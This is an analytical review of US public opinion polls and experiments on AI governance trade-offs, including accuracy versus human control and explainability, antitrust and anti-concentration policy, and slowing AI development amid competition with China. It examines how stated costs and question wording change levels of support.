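The researchers then made people choose between accuracy and explainability. In the largest study, 1,344 Americans moved a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but not at all explainable and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. They did this for five uses: allocating vaccines, sending emergency responders after a hurricane, reviewing insurance claims, hiring, and choosing standby passengers for a flight. On average, they preferred accuracy.

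The preference for accuracy was modest. The average position was a little under a quarter of a standard deviation from the neutral point. If the answers followed a bell curve, about 59% of people would have favored accuracy, and 41% would have favored keeping explanations even if that meant less accuracy.

High stakes made people favor accuracy slightly more, but also rate explanations as more important. Both can be true because a patient facing a dangerous operation has more reason to want an explanation and the right decision, and may care even more about the decision.

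The slider also presented an unusually extreme trade-off, because an AI that is "not at all accurate" is of little use, however well people understand it. People might answer differently if an explainable system were right 93% of the time and an unexplainable one 95%. The instructions defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge may have made accuracy sound more attractive.

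### Doctors, officials and social workers

A *citizens' jury* brings a small group of ordinary people together to hear evidence and discuss an issue. The jurors in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision making* also tended to put accuracy first in healthcare, but in other areas they valued explanations at least as much as accuracy. They said explanations help people learn from a decision and improve their prospects, and help humans find and correct a system's biases.

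One explanation for this difference is that people agree more about what counts as a correct answer in medicine than in other fields. A tumor is either there or not, and doctors can often find out later whether the AI was right. But an "accurate" hiring system might accurately repeat an employer's past prejudices, and an applicant would need to know the reasons for its decision in order to object.

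In other experiments on medical AI, respondents gave more weight to doctors' involvement. *Determinants of Citizen Acceptability of Predictive Tools in Children's Social Care* (Bogiatzis-Gibbons, 2025) compares two of the earlier conjoint studies. Ploug and colleagues found in 2021 that human involvement and explanations mattered more than accuracy in medical diagnosis. Horvath and colleagues found in 2023 that accuracy mattered most when an AI helped officials process visas or parking permits, and that human involvement had a modest effect.

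The subject may explain the difference, but the wording may too. Ploug and colleagues described the AI only as equally good as a doctor, "somewhat better" or "significantly better". Bogiatzis-Gibbons notes that such vague descriptions may have made accuracy seem less important. A patient might insist on a doctor when the AI is "somewhat better" but reconsider on learning that the AI misses two cancers in a hundred and the doctor misses ten.

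More recent studies show that people want doctors involved, but not how many mistakes they would accept in return. The Australians who would pay about US$79 more for a clinician to oversee AI in cancer treatment would give up money rather than accuracy. The ASCO Post's *Most People Trust AI Less Than Physicians, Survey Finds* describes two national American surveys, reported in January 2026, in which most people were reluctant to use AI to diagnose their own condition. Some of them may have been reluctant because they believe a doctor is more accurate, like the people who expected the piloted drone to hit fewer civilians.

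Bogiatzis-Gibbons designed his own conjoint experiment to quantify both sides of the trade-off. Its registration, *Public Attitudes Towards AI in Children's Social Care* (2025), describes a plan to survey 2,211 British adults in July and August 2025. Participants would choose between computer programs that help social workers decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate.

Respondents would first read that for every 100 children referred to them, social workers on their own miss 10 who are at risk and needlessly investigate 10 who are safe. Each program would reduce either number by 0 to 10. The programs would also differ in how easily people could understand them in general and their predictions about a particular child, and in what the social worker had to do. Some would only make a recommendation, while others would make a preliminary decision that stood unless the social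 worker overrode it.

That last feature separates two kinds of human control that most studies merge. It also lets the researcher measure how much people value a safeguard by how many additional missed children they would accept to keep it. Suppose people were indifferent between a program that only makes recommendations and misses five at-risk children in every 100, and one that makes preliminary decisions and misses three. They would then accept two more missed children in every 100 to keep the decision with the social worker.

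### Where human control survives

The studies differ too much in their measures for a ranking, but they can be compared by what people stood to lose.

| Kind of human control | What people lose by keeping it | Effect on support |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot chooses the target (Rosendorf and colleagues) | Somewhat more risk to civilians | Falls from about 87% to 39% |
| A pilot chooses the target (Rosendorf and colleagues) | Much more risk to civilians | Falls from about 87% to 34% |
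| A human controls the system (Kreps and colleagues) | 85% precision instead of 90% | Preference for human control disappears |
| People can understand the decision (Nussberger and colleagues) | Accuracy | Modest preference for accuracy |
| People can understand the decision (citizens' juries) | Accuracy | Accuracy leads in healthcare, but not elsewhere |
| A human is involved in diagnosis (Ploug and colleagues) | An AI "better" than a doctor | Human involvement still matters more |

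People's support for human control is more likely to survive a stated cost when they morally object to machines making that kind of decision. High stakes alone don't explain why some people keep human control, since they pushed people toward accuracy in the slider study. In the drone experiment, some respondents wrote that only a human should decide to kill, or that computers lack compassion. Horowitz and Maxey (2026), in *Morally opposed*, also found that moral conviction is common in attitudes to autonomous weapons, although some attitudes depend on outcomes, especially the protection of civilians.

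Rosendorf and colleagues measured concern about human dignity with three questions, one of which asked whether only humans should be allowed to kill other humans. People who were more concerned were less likely to choose the autonomous drone overall, but many of them seem to have set that concern aside when the piloted drone posed even a modestly greater risk to civilians. This is unsurprising, since protecting civilians is also a moral aim.

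Some respondents may choose human control out of distrust rather than principle. Someone who reads that an autonomous drone hits fewer civilians may not believe it, or may expect the drone to fail in a new situation. That person might choose the human pilot to save lives, but would appear to accept more deaths for the sake of human control. The third of respondents who kept the pilot even at a much higher stated risk could include many such people.

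Researchers could distinguish the two groups by asking people, after they chose a drone, which one they really expected to kill more civilians. Those who chose the piloted drone and expected it to kill more would be knowingly accepting the extra deaths. The others who chose it might change their minds if the technology built up a convincing record.

### Older answers about weaker systems

Most of this evidence is old by the standards of AI. Nussberger and colleagues finished collecting data in 2021, and Rosendorf and colleagues and Kreps and colleagues ran their main experiments in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. *Morally opposed* appeared in a journal in 2026 but had circulated as a manuscript by 2020. In the drone experiment, some respondents said they chose the human pilot because AI was not yet advanced enough to recognize targets.

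People who have since used much better systems may expect fewer mistakes. Going by the drone results, support for the human pilot might fall only from 93% to about 87% if the public came to see the two drones as equally accurate. If people came to see the autonomous drone as somewhat more accurate, most might prefer it. But experience with AI could also make people more aware of its failures and lead them to expect more mistakes.

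The 2026 surveys confirm earlier findings that people are least comfortable with machines that kill without human involvement and that patients value a clinician's oversight. They don't repeat the earlier tests of how much accuracy people would give up for human control.

*Moral Repugnance and Artificial Intelligence* (Chan and Kurtis, 2026), an experiment registered in May, was designed to measure how many people would accept AI if it outperformed humans by enough, and how many would refuse however well it performed. The researchers planned to ask about 1,500 Americans whether they would replace human decisions with AI in either weapons or courts. Half would consider a fully autonomous AI, and half an AI with a human who authorizes each decision or can override it. The first question would assume that the AI and humans get equal results. For people who refuse, the researchers would then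 raise the AI's advantage in steps from 1% to 100%, stopping when the person accepts or has refused every offer.

The design also includes a test with real money. The researchers set aside $100 for an organization that opposes AI in the relevant field, such as Stop Killer Robots. Participants can cancel, reduce, keep, increase or double the donation, but they earn the largest bonus, 75 cents, by leaving it unchanged. Participants who double it give up the whole bonus if the researchers draw their answer. The sum is tiny, but anyone who gives it up has paid something for their view. Because the experiment treats authorizing and overriding as one kind of oversight, it won't show whether people want a human to approve every decision or only to be able to step in.

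## Limits on concentrated power when growth or access is at stake

*Anti-concentration* is the principle that no small group of companies, people or states should hold most of the power that AI gives. It differs from human control, which concerns whether people or machines make a decision. The principle is popular when stated in general terms. In a YouGov survey of 1,275 adults in July 2026, 71% said large tech companies have too much power and 2% said too little, according to Axios' *Americans say large tech companies have too much power* (2026). The Little Tech Association, which represents about 200 smaller tech companies and wants checks on their larger rivals, paid for the survey.

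Agreeing with the principle doesn't commit anyone to a particular policy. There are at least four kinds, with different costs and opponents:

| Policy | What it might do | Main possible cost | Likely opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition law (*antitrust*) | Break up dominant companies or block mergers | Free or convenient services disappear | Large tech companies and people who like their products |
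| Public AI infrastructure | Build government-run computing centers | Higher taxes | People who want a smaller government |
| Shared decisions | Give communities a say in how companies use AI | Delay | Companies and people who want faster progress |
| Shared wealth | Tax AI profits or take shares in AI companies | Less investment | Shareholders and defenders of property rights |

Policies that spread the benefits of AI can also conflict with limits on concentrated power. A government that owned half of every AI company could spread the profits widely and still hold more power than any company does now. Cheaper AI for schools would widen access but might bring the dominant companies more customers.

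### Wide agreement and low priority

In Fathom's survey, which covered principles with and without trade-offs, the items on access and public investment came last. Only 36% rated it "very important" for the government to build public AI infrastructure, compared with 40% for cheaper AI for schools and nonprofits and 43% for community input in AI decisions. Fathom says these items still do well when weaker answers are included, and describes support for equitable access as "wide but shallow".

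The value-and-cost model shows how support can be broad but drop sharply when there is a cost. With the same cutoffs as before (above 0 for important, above 1 for very important) and a standard deviation of 1, if 36% call public infrastructure very important, the model implies that 74% call it at least important. For child safety, which 90% rated very important, the total is 99%. At a cost of 1, support for infrastructure would fall from 74% to 36%, while support for child safety would fall only from 99% to 90%.

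When respondents had to choose, 50% preferred public AI infrastructure and 37% preferred leaving it to private companies. At least 14% of respondents must have chosen public infrastructure without rating it very important. On decision-making, 53% preferred sharing it and 35% preferred leaving it to companies. As Fathom describes the choices, neither mentioned taxes or delay, so the results show whom people would rather put in charge, but not how much tax or delay they would accept.

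Fathom attributes the narrow margins to worries about American competitiveness. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Americans want Antimonopoly AI Regulations, Public AI Capacity* (2023) suggests that dislike of big government could be just as important. Of the 1,006 adults it surveyed in September 2023, 77% supported a team of government experts to help federal agencies use AI. They then read an argument that government is already too big and should hire contractors, and a reply that contractors charge high fees and serve their own interests. Afterward, 62% chose the government experts. Support fell from 65% to 44% among Republicans, but only from 86% to 82% among Democrats. A public computing center would cost far more than a team of experts, so the argument about big government might reduce support for it even more.

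The Vanderbilt survey also found 73% to 76% support for a public AI hub, depending on the reason given for it. Both versions of the question described worries about big AI companies and offered no argument against the hub. Neither had a "not sure" option, but that explains only part of the difference from Fathom's survey, where 50% chose public infrastructure. Excluding people who didn't pick a side raises that figure only to 57%.

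### Sharing the money or the power

Shared wealth is more popular than shared infrastructure. In Fathom's survey, 71% supported a public fund to share wealth from AI. The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* describes a Verasight survey of 1,690 adults, in which 69% supported making AI companies give half their stock to such a fund. The question, as Schena (2026) reports it, mentioned no drawback for the public. Support was still 64% when the question linked the plan to Senator Bernie Sanders, according to InvestmentNews' *Americans back sharing AI wealth as debate over industry’s economic benefits grows* (2026).

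Taking half of a company's stock is an enormous cost, but respondents could assume someone else would pay it. The Next Web lists the main objections, including property rights and the risk of discouraging investment. Pollsters could test support better by telling people that the plan might lower the value of their own retirement savings.

Support for the fund is also weak evidence that people want to spread power. Sanders's bill would give the public voting rights and seats on company boards, and Fortune (2026) notes that the federal government would gain power through those votes. But many supporters may only want the money. JUST Capital found that 65% of Americans think everyone should benefit financially from the wealth AI companies generate. Almost every group's first choice was a cash payment funded by a tax on AI profits, which would not change who controls the companies. The youngest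 respondents leaned toward public ownership and similar measures instead.

The heaviest AI users in Fathom's survey split 52% to 46% on requiring AI companies to contribute to public benefit. Fathom concludes that the people most familiar with AI are the least convinced that it should serve public purposes. But these users are somewhat more Republican, younger and more male than average, so familiarity may not explain their views. If they made up a fifth of the sample, chance alone could produce a lead of up to about 10 points, which is larger than the 6-point lead in the survey.

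### Distrust of companies is not trust in government

In November and December 2025, YouGov surveyed 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over for the AI developer Anthropic. Only 15% trusted AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey (Anthropic, 2026). In September 2026, a Quinnipiac University poll found that 24% had "a lot of" or "some" trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 45% had none.

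Fathom's results look very different:

| Trust in... | Anthropic | Fathom |
|---|---|---|
| Independent experts | 43% | 71% |
| AI companies (Anthropic) or tech companies (Fathom) | 15% | 61% |
| Federal government (Anthropic) or federal agencies (Fathom) | 20% | 51% |

The wording probably explains much of the gap. Fathom asked who could ensure that AI has guardrails, and someone might trust a company to build a safety feature but not to decide how society uses AI. Quinnipiac's result is much closer to Anthropic's, as is the Little Tech Association's, in which fewer than one in five trusted Big Tech to manage AI. Independent experts came first in both Anthropic's and Fathom's surveys, but companies ranked above federal agencies in Fathom's and below the federal government in Anthropic's.

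Distrust of companies could lead people to support limits on them, but a government would have to design and enforce most of those limits. In Anthropic's survey, 15% trusted AI companies and 20% trusted the federal government, so at least 65% expressed trust in neither. The anti-Big Tech group Tech Oversight (2026) found that 55% had little or no trust in the Trump administration to regulate AI in a way that protects the public, while 36% had at least a fair amount.

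Voters also disagree about whether Big Tech or big government is the bigger danger. In June 2026, 52% called Big Tech the greater threat to the country's future and 47% said big government, according to Fox News' *Move over Big Brother, voters see Big Tech as greater threat*. In 2019, the figures were 35% and 58%. Despite this large shift, nearly half of voters still see government, which would enforce any limits on tech companies, as the greater threat.

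People who don't trust the government can still choose it as the lesser evil. If Anthropic's and Fathom's surveys describe the same public, at least 30% would choose public AI infrastructure even though they don't trust the federal government to make decisions about AI. Their support might depend heavily on who would run the infrastructure.

### Breaking up companies at a stated cost

In the Little Tech Association's poll, 68% supported using existing antitrust laws against tech companies, 3% opposed it, and 29% took neither side. The question stated no cost. Industry groups have paid for polls that do state costs, and the results were very different.

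TechNet's *National Tech Attitudes Survey* (2025) asked 2,020 registered voters about break-ups in April 2025. TechNet is the network of tech executives that also polled on blocking state AI laws. A year later, NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, surveyed 2,880 likely voters for its *April 2026 Antitrust Survey* (2026). The polling firm Echelon Insights conducted both surveys. The Vanderbilt survey, whose sponsor favors limits on big AI companies, asked specifically about breaking up those companies.

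| Question | Sponsor | For limits | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break up big AI companies, which say they could provide better services with more control | Vanderbilt | 68% | 32% |
| Break up large businesses or prevent mergers, with no cost stated | TechNet | 51% | 28% |
| Don't break up tech companies, because people might have to pay for free services | TechNet | 25% | 63% |
| Adopt European antitrust rules, if it might mean losing convenient features | NetChoice | 25% | 56% |

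Support for break-ups fell from 51% to 25% when TechNet asked about free services such as Gmail, WhatsApp and "many AI tools". The question's wording, as well as the prospect of paying for these services, may explain the drop. It asked people to agree with a statement that gave a reason to oppose break-ups and no counterargument. The sample came from Lucid, where Cruz and colleagues found that about 12% of respondents agreed with statements regardless of content. If the same share of TechNet's sample did so, agreement among everyone else would be about 58% rather than 63%. Most of the opposition would remain, though the one-sided reason could still account for a good deal of it.

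A more balanced question in the same survey suggests that many people don't expect the harm. When TechNet asked what antitrust lawsuits would do to products and services, 25% said they would make them worse, 19% said better, 32% expected no change and 24% weren't sure. So at least 38% of voters agreed with the statement about free services without expecting worse products. Some may have expected higher prices instead, but others may have accepted the statement because they had no view of their own.

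TechNet also reports that support for antitrust "plummets" to 25% when the targets are American tech companies. Respondents chose between letting the companies grow and improve their products and continuing "the Biden administration's" efforts to break them up. Compared with the general question, support fell by 42 points among Republicans but only 9 among Democrats, so Biden's name probably caused much of the drop.

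NetChoice's 56% is better evidence that people respond to a stated loss, because the question described a specific one, such as losing Google Maps previews in search results. But three questions critical of European policy came just before it. In the first, 35% called European-style antitrust a good idea and 43% a bad one, after reading that some economists blame regulation for Europe's stagnation. So losing the features may have reduced support for the policy by about 10 points, on top of any drop caused by the earlier criticism.

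NetChoice's *72% of Americans Want Regulators to Focus on Lowering Prices* (2026) claims that voters prefer an antitrust standard based on benefits to consumers "over structural breakups". The survey never asked them to choose between the two. It did find that only 2% named breaking up large tech companies as one of their top two issues, which fits Fathom's finding of low priority. (Winning the AI race against China also got 2%.)

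Other polls have similar problems. *Americans Don’t want to Break Up Big Tech*, from the advocacy group Digital Liberty, reports that 59% would oppose separating Google from services such as Gmail if that meant slower, paid or less regulated services. An average across these losses can't show which one people minded. Next TV's *Netchoice Survey* notes that in an earlier industry poll, opposition to break-ups depended on the question describing bad effects for consumers.

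### Experiments on antitrust

For *International economic relations and American support for antitrust policy*, Brutger and Pond surveyed 2,843 Americans in summer 2020, all recruited through Lucid and screened with an attention check. Everyone read a short description of antitrust law. Among those given no further argument, 58.7% wanted stronger laws. Among those randomly assigned to read that such laws might put American companies at a disadvantage against foreign rivals, 48.5% did.

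That 10-point fall is much smaller than the 26-point difference between TechNet's two questions, although the surveys described different costs. Brutger and Pond found no sign that the effect differed for people who mentioned tech companies when explaining their answers. Nobody read a counterargument alongside the claim. The answer scale also had a midpoint, so some people may have moved to neutral rather than turned against antitrust.

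A second experiment tested why people support antitrust. In *Who Wants to Break Up Big Firms?*, Perez-Truglia and Yusof (2026) assigned 4,016 Americans to one of five real cases involving Google, Meta, Apple, Live Nation or the eyewear company Luxottica. Randomly selected groups then read about the company's market share, its harm to consumers, its unfair practices or an unrelated scandal. Evidence of harm to consumers raised support for remedies such as a break-up by 0.28 standard deviations, and the effect was still visible a month later. Information about market share had little or no effect on support, even though it raised people's estimates of the company's share by 6.8 percentage points.

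This suggests that people may not object to concentrated power itself. If they did, learning that a company controls more of its market should make them more willing to limit it. Perez-Truglia and Yusof conclude that people favor action when they think dominance harms consumers, not merely because a company is large. But market share is only one kind of power. A person might not care who sells most of the glasses but care a lot about who controls a technology that could affect elections or armies. None of the five cases tested attitudes toward that kind of power.

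### What would test the principle for AI

There is little evidence on AI itself, and one relevant survey covers officials rather than the general public. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,028 elected officials from American counties, towns and cities in 2022 and 2023. Fifty-eight percent agreed that stronger antitrust policies would be beneficial in response to AI, compared with 80% for stricter data privacy rules. Each official rated 5 of 15 policies, so about 340 answered the antitrust question. It was an agree/disagree question with no stated cost.

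The closest test of the general public's views is Vanderbilt's question about breaking up big AI companies. It presented both sides, but it listed several benefits of a break-up and only the companies' vague claim about better services against it. The question also dates from 2023. No published survey appears to have randomly varied what people would have to give up to limit the power of AI companies.

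A pollster could do so with a question like this, filling each bracket at random:

> A few companies own most of the computing power used to build advanced AI. Under a proposed law, no company could own more than a fifth of it. Companies above the limit would have to sell the excess to [several smaller companies / a federal agency]. Safety rules would stay the same. The law would add [nothing / $5 / $20 / $60] a month to the average household's spending on online services. Would you vote for or against this law, or are you not sure?

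The prices would show how quickly support falls when respondents expect to pay. Comparing the two kinds of buyer, a single federal agency and several smaller companies, would help separate dislike of big companies from dislike of concentrated power. People who mainly want power spread out should be more willing to pay when the computing power goes to the smaller companies, since the agency could become a dominant owner itself. If support were just as high for the agency, many people might object more to who holds the power than to how few hold it.

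The design has eight groups. Detecting a drop in support from 60% to 50% between any two would require about 390 people per group, or roughly 3,100 in total before allowing for weighting.

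## Slowing down when another country might lead

Brutger and Pond found that support for stronger antitrust laws fell by 10 points when people read that American companies might lose ground to foreign rivals. Opponents of slowing AI development likewise argue that American companies might lose ground to China. In polls that don't mention another country, most Americans want a slower pace. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 64% of adults in AP-NORC's September poll called the pace too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. Results from polls that do mention a rival range from a four-to-one majority for caution to an even split.

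### Slowing down, coordinating and giving up control

In Fathom's survey from early 2026, 83% of respondents supported slowing the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, until its risks are better understood. Respondents were almost evenly divided on whether countries should coordinate to manage the slowdown. Axios reports 47% support for international cooperation, falling to 34% if the United States would have to cede control.

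The 83% figure came from a question about slowing down, while the 47% and 34% figures came from questions about an international arrangement for doing so. The drop therefore can't be read as one principle losing support as its cost rises. Neither Fathom's article nor Axios prints the exact questions, but their descriptions are clear enough to show this difference.

Of the 49-point fall, 36 points came when the question added coordination, before any mention of ceding control. So at least 36% of respondents supported slowing AGI but did not support coordinating with other countries to do it. Some may have wanted the United States to slow down by itself. Others may have expected rivals to break their promises. Neither view requires giving up any caution for the sake of an American lead.

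The last 13-point drop is better evidence of how a cost affects support, because the policy stayed roughly the same and only the loss of control was new. The drop equals about 28% of the earlier support for cooperation. If the same people answered both questions, some may have repeated their first answer to be consistent, which would have made the drop smaller.

Fathom also gave respondents a forced choice between international coordination on AGI and the United States keeping full control of its AI trajectory. Coordination led by 49% to 41%. With about 2,000 respondents, a lead of up to about 4 points could arise by chance, so coordination was probably ahead, but not by much. At least 15% chose coordination over full US control but did not support coordination that gave up some control. These answers seem contradictory, because anything short of full control means giving some up, but some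 respondents may have disliked both options, and others may not have noticed the implication until another question stated it.

Fathom concludes that people want AI they can trust, "but not at the cost of American leadership". That goes beyond the results, because the question that lowered support was about control, which is different from leadership. A treaty that froze every country's AI at its current level would reduce American control but preserve any American lead. A country can also keep full control of its decisions and still fall behind.

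### Fear of extinction and fear of falling behind

A Politico poll asked more directly about the lead in September 2026. A few days earlier, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called on the top American AI companies to cooperate on slowing down, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman had endorsed the idea. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) quotes Politico's summary of the poll. Sixty-three percent saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity, yet respondents were "split on whether it's acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind" to reduce that risk. Donald Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize keeping the lead. The summary doesn't include percentages for the split.

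According to Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, "real possibility" covers every answer from a "moderate" chance that AI could wipe people out to "almost certain", which 17% of respondents chose. Another 22% saw a very small risk or none.

People who see a moderate chance of extinction might still worry about coming second because they expect China to build the dangerous system anyway. They might also worry more about what people will do with AI than about what AI will do on its own. In the Quinnipiac University Poll from the same month, 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but 52% worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% worried more about AI agents doing so autonomously. For someone in the larger group, a hostile government with the best AI is part of the threat, so a slowdown that helped that government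 might not seem safe.

Politico also asked whether AI is now so advanced that development should pause, and Landymore reports that 48% thought so. Among Kamala Harris voters, 58% favored a pause and 28% wanted to continue building powerful AI because of its potential benefits. Trump voters were about evenly divided, at 44% to 40%, and a 4-point lead in a subgroup of this poll could easily be chance. The argument against pausing here was about AI's benefits rather than competition with other countries.

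The 48% probably includes many people who don't want a complete halt. Quinnipiac's poll gave four options, and only 30% wanted companies to stop for now, while 47% preferred to slow down. CBS News also found that more people preferred slowing down to stopping. Politico's question, as Landymore describes it, didn't offer slowing down as an option. If the two polls reached people with the same views, and everyone in Quinnipiac's 30% would also support a pause, then about four in ten of those who wanted to slow down must have chosen the pause to reach 48%.

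### Wanting the lead and wanting caution

Most Americans say it is important for the United States to lead in AI. In *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025), by the nonprofit research organization RAND, 2,000 adults rated its importance from 0 to 10. Seventy-two percent gave it at least a 6, including 37% who gave it a 10. They were about equally concerned about China leading. RAND concludes that the public appears to agree that winning the race should be "a top national priority".

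But a question about the importance of leading also asks about a principle without stating its costs, so American leadership may poll well for the same reasons that human control does. RAND's respondents didn't rank leadership against any other priority, so the survey can't show that leadership is a top priority.

Other surveys show that many people want both a lead and caution. In Gallup's 2025 survey, 79% called a US lead important, and at least 59% must have wanted both. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a Future of Life Institute survey conducted by the firm Bryson Gillette in the fall of 2025, shows a similar overlap. In that survey, 60% called competing with other countries a good reason to develop AI that performs as well as human experts. Nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, so at least about a third must have held both views.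 By the same arithmetic, at least about a quarter called competition a good reason to develop expert-level AI but also supported an immediate pause until there is proof of safety.

Competition also ranked sixth of the seven reasons on Bryson Gillette's list, well behind curing diseases (83%) and economic growth (70%). For AI that far exceeds human abilities, it ranked third of six, at 59%. People rated each reason separately, so these rankings don't show which reason they would choose if they could pick only one.

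The best evidence that people can favor caution over staying ahead when asked to choose comes from a Fox News poll. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that about eight in ten registered voters favored a careful approach to manage potential risks, while two in ten preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China. Majorities in every group favored caution, though Republicans, men and voters over 65 were more willing than others to advance rapidly. The pollsters drew the 1,001 respondents at random from a national voter file, and interviewers spoke to most of them by phone, so careless clicking on an opt-in panel can't explain the result.

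The wording may have helped, since few people would call themselves careless. The question also didn't say that being careful would make the United States lose its lead, so a voter could choose caution while expecting the country to stay ahead. The Change Research poll from April 2026 is harder to explain that way, because a majority of voters still preferred stricter rules when told that China might take the lead as a result.

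Voters might also choose caution because they doubt there is a lead to protect. Vigers and Lall report that only 12% of respondents in Gallup's survey thought the United States was moving ahead of other countries in AI, while 34% thought it was keeping pace, 22% thought it was falling behind, and 32% weren't sure. In *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals*, Seth (2026) describes a Pew survey in which more than a third of Americans named China as the leader. A warning about "losing the lead" means little to people who think it is already gone, though they may still worry about falling further behind.

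Opinions about the race might change as people become more familiar with AI, but the evidence is mixed. RAND found that people who called themselves more familiar with AI applications thought American leadership more important, and Fathom found that the heaviest AI users were the most willing to trade governance for speed. Bryson Gillette tested people's knowledge of AI's current abilities. High scorers were more likely than low scorers to call competition a good reason to build expert-level AI (66% to 58%). They were also more likely to say the risk of systems pursuing their goals in harmful ways was a good reason not to build it (72% to 56%). Better-informed people therefore seem to take both sides of the trade-off more seriously.

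### Whom people would trust to run powerful AI

RAND's survey also asked about cooperation, and its results seem to conflict with Fathom's. Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle (2026), in *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed*, report that 78% of respondents rated the importance of monitoring and overseeing the most capable AI systems at least 6 out of 10. At least half of the sample must therefore have rated both oversight and American leadership 6 or higher.

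The survey then asked whom respondents would "trust most to manage and operate" increasingly capable AI. They could choose one of six answers:

- the US government
- a foreign government
- private firms
- a public-private partnership
- a multinational partnership
- no oversight necessary

They could also answer "none of the above", which was the most common single response. Among people who chose one of the six, more than half picked one of the two partnerships. The US government and private firms had moderate support.

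Sargent and colleagues treat "none of the above" as having no opinion. But someone who distrusts every institution on the list would also naturally choose it, and many Americans distrust both AI companies and the federal government. If respondents chose it for that reason, the survey shows less enthusiasm for partnerships than the researchers suggest.

They also examined how people's attitudes were related to the institution they chose. In their statistical model, each extra point of concern about Chinese leadership multiplied the odds of choosing the US government over a multinational partnership by about 1.2, other answers being equal. Moving from 0 to 10 on the scale therefore multiplied the odds by about six. (The link between concern about China and choosing the multinational partnership was too weak to distinguish from zero. Setting it to exactly zero reduces the factor of six to about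 four.) Over the same range, belief in the importance of American leadership multiplied the odds by only about two, while belief in monitoring multiplied the odds of choosing the multinational partnership over the US government by about 2.6.

This suggests that people turn away from international institutions more because they fear China than because they want America to be first. The two attitudes are only moderately correlated (0.56). People who knew more about AI applications were no more worried about China leading, which RAND takes as a sign that the worry comes from broader views of China rather than from views about AI.

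Unlike Fathom's, this question was about who should manage and operate powerful AI, and it did not imply that a multinational partnership would slow development or limit American decisions. Some respondents may have pictured the United States running AI jointly with Britain and Japan, so their answers do not show support for a treaty with China.

### Why the polls disagree

The table compares six of these questions, as the pollsters and news reports describe them.

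| Question | Who would slow down | What it mentioned about other countries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fathom, slowing AGI | Not specified | Nothing | 83% support it |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, pace of AI | AI companies in the US | Nothing | 77% would stop or slow down |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Not specified | Speed would keep the US ahead of countries like China | About 80% choose care, 20% speed |
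| Change Research, April 2026 | The US, through stricter rules | China might take the lead | A majority prefer stricter rules |
| Politico, September 2026 | The US | The US might fall behind | Split |
| Fathom, coordination that cedes control | Several countries | The US would give up some control | 34% support it |

A first difference is how likely people think the country is to lose its lead if it slows down. Suppose a slowdown raises the chance of losing the lead by *p*, and losing it has a cost of *L*. The expected cost of slowing down is then *c* = *pL*. Take the public from the first section whose average value for a principle is 1, with a standard deviation of 1, and set *L* at 2. If everyone thinks a slowdown raises the chance of losing the lead by 10 percentage points, 79% will support it. If they think it raises that chance by 50 points, 50% will. If they consider the loss certain,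 only 16% will. The same public could therefore produce both Fox's large majority and Politico's split, if Politico's wording made the loss seem more likely. None of these pollsters appears to have asked people to estimate *p*.

Support should also depend on whether rivals slow down. A country that slows down alone risks its lead and may not gain much safety, since other countries can still build the dangerous system. In the example with *p* at 50%, if slowing down alone brings each person only half the benefit, support drops from 50% to 16%. If every country slows down together and nobody expects the lead to change, support is 84%.

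Fathom found far less support for international coordination than for slowing AGI in general, even though, on this reasoning, a joint slowdown should be the popular version. Perhaps respondents to the general question assumed that everyone would slow down. They may also doubt that a rival would keep its side of an agreement, which would make a joint slowdown look like a unilateral one. Or they may object to other countries having any say over American technology, even if the agreement worked. In the seven-country conjoint experiment, Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules, and Chinese respondents preferred national ones, so neither public seems especially eager for a joint approach.

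Pollsters could test which explanation is right by randomly assigning each respondent to one of three versions of the same slowdown. In the first, the United States slows down alone. In the second, China promises to slow down too. In the third, inspectors also check that both countries comply. Low support for the second version and high support for the third would point to distrust of China. If inspections made no difference, the objection would more likely be to the agreement itself.

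Support for cooperation also depends on which countries are involved. In Gallup's survey, 42% wanted the United States to develop AI with a broad coalition of allies and friendly countries, 19% with a smaller group of its closest allies, and 14% independently. But when Fox News asked in May 2026 whether the country should coordinate with "other countries" on AI regulation, 51% said it should and 49% preferred to act independently, as Balara reports. Gallup offered only friendly partners, while Fox's "other countries" could include China. The questions also covered different activities, since Gallup asked about developing AI and Fox about regulating it. Fox's December poll shows that people don't necessarily abandon caution when a question names China, but naming it probably reduces support for cooperation.

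### Whether caution could become a party issue

Democrats and Republicans agree about much of this for now, but they agree less about cooperation abroad than about safety at home. In the table, Politico's figures are for Harris and Trump voters, and the others are for people who identify with each party.

| Position | Democrats or Harris voters | Republicans or Trump voters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
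| Protecting the public comes before innovation (Fox News, May 2026) | 83% | 77% | 6 |
| Keep safety rules even if AI develops more slowly (Gallup, 2025) | 88% | 79% | 9 |
| At least a moderate chance that AI destroys humanity (Politico) | 70% | 60% | 10 |
| AI is advanced enough to pause development (Politico) | 58% | 44% | 14 |
| Coordinate with other countries (Fox News, May 2026) | About 60% | About 40% | About 20 |
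| Develop AI with a broad coalition of allies (Gallup, 2025) | 58% | 30% | 28 |

Fathom's results fit this pattern. Republicans were the only group in its survey that preferred national control to international coordination on AGI. But only 19% of Republicans in Gallup's survey wanted the country to develop AI independently, and more preferred working with a large or small group of allies.

Most of the wider partisan gaps may have little to do with AI. Republicans and Democrats already disagree about international agreements on many subjects, so when a question mentions one, people may answer as they would about trade or climate. Questions about safety standards have less connection to existing partisan disagreements.

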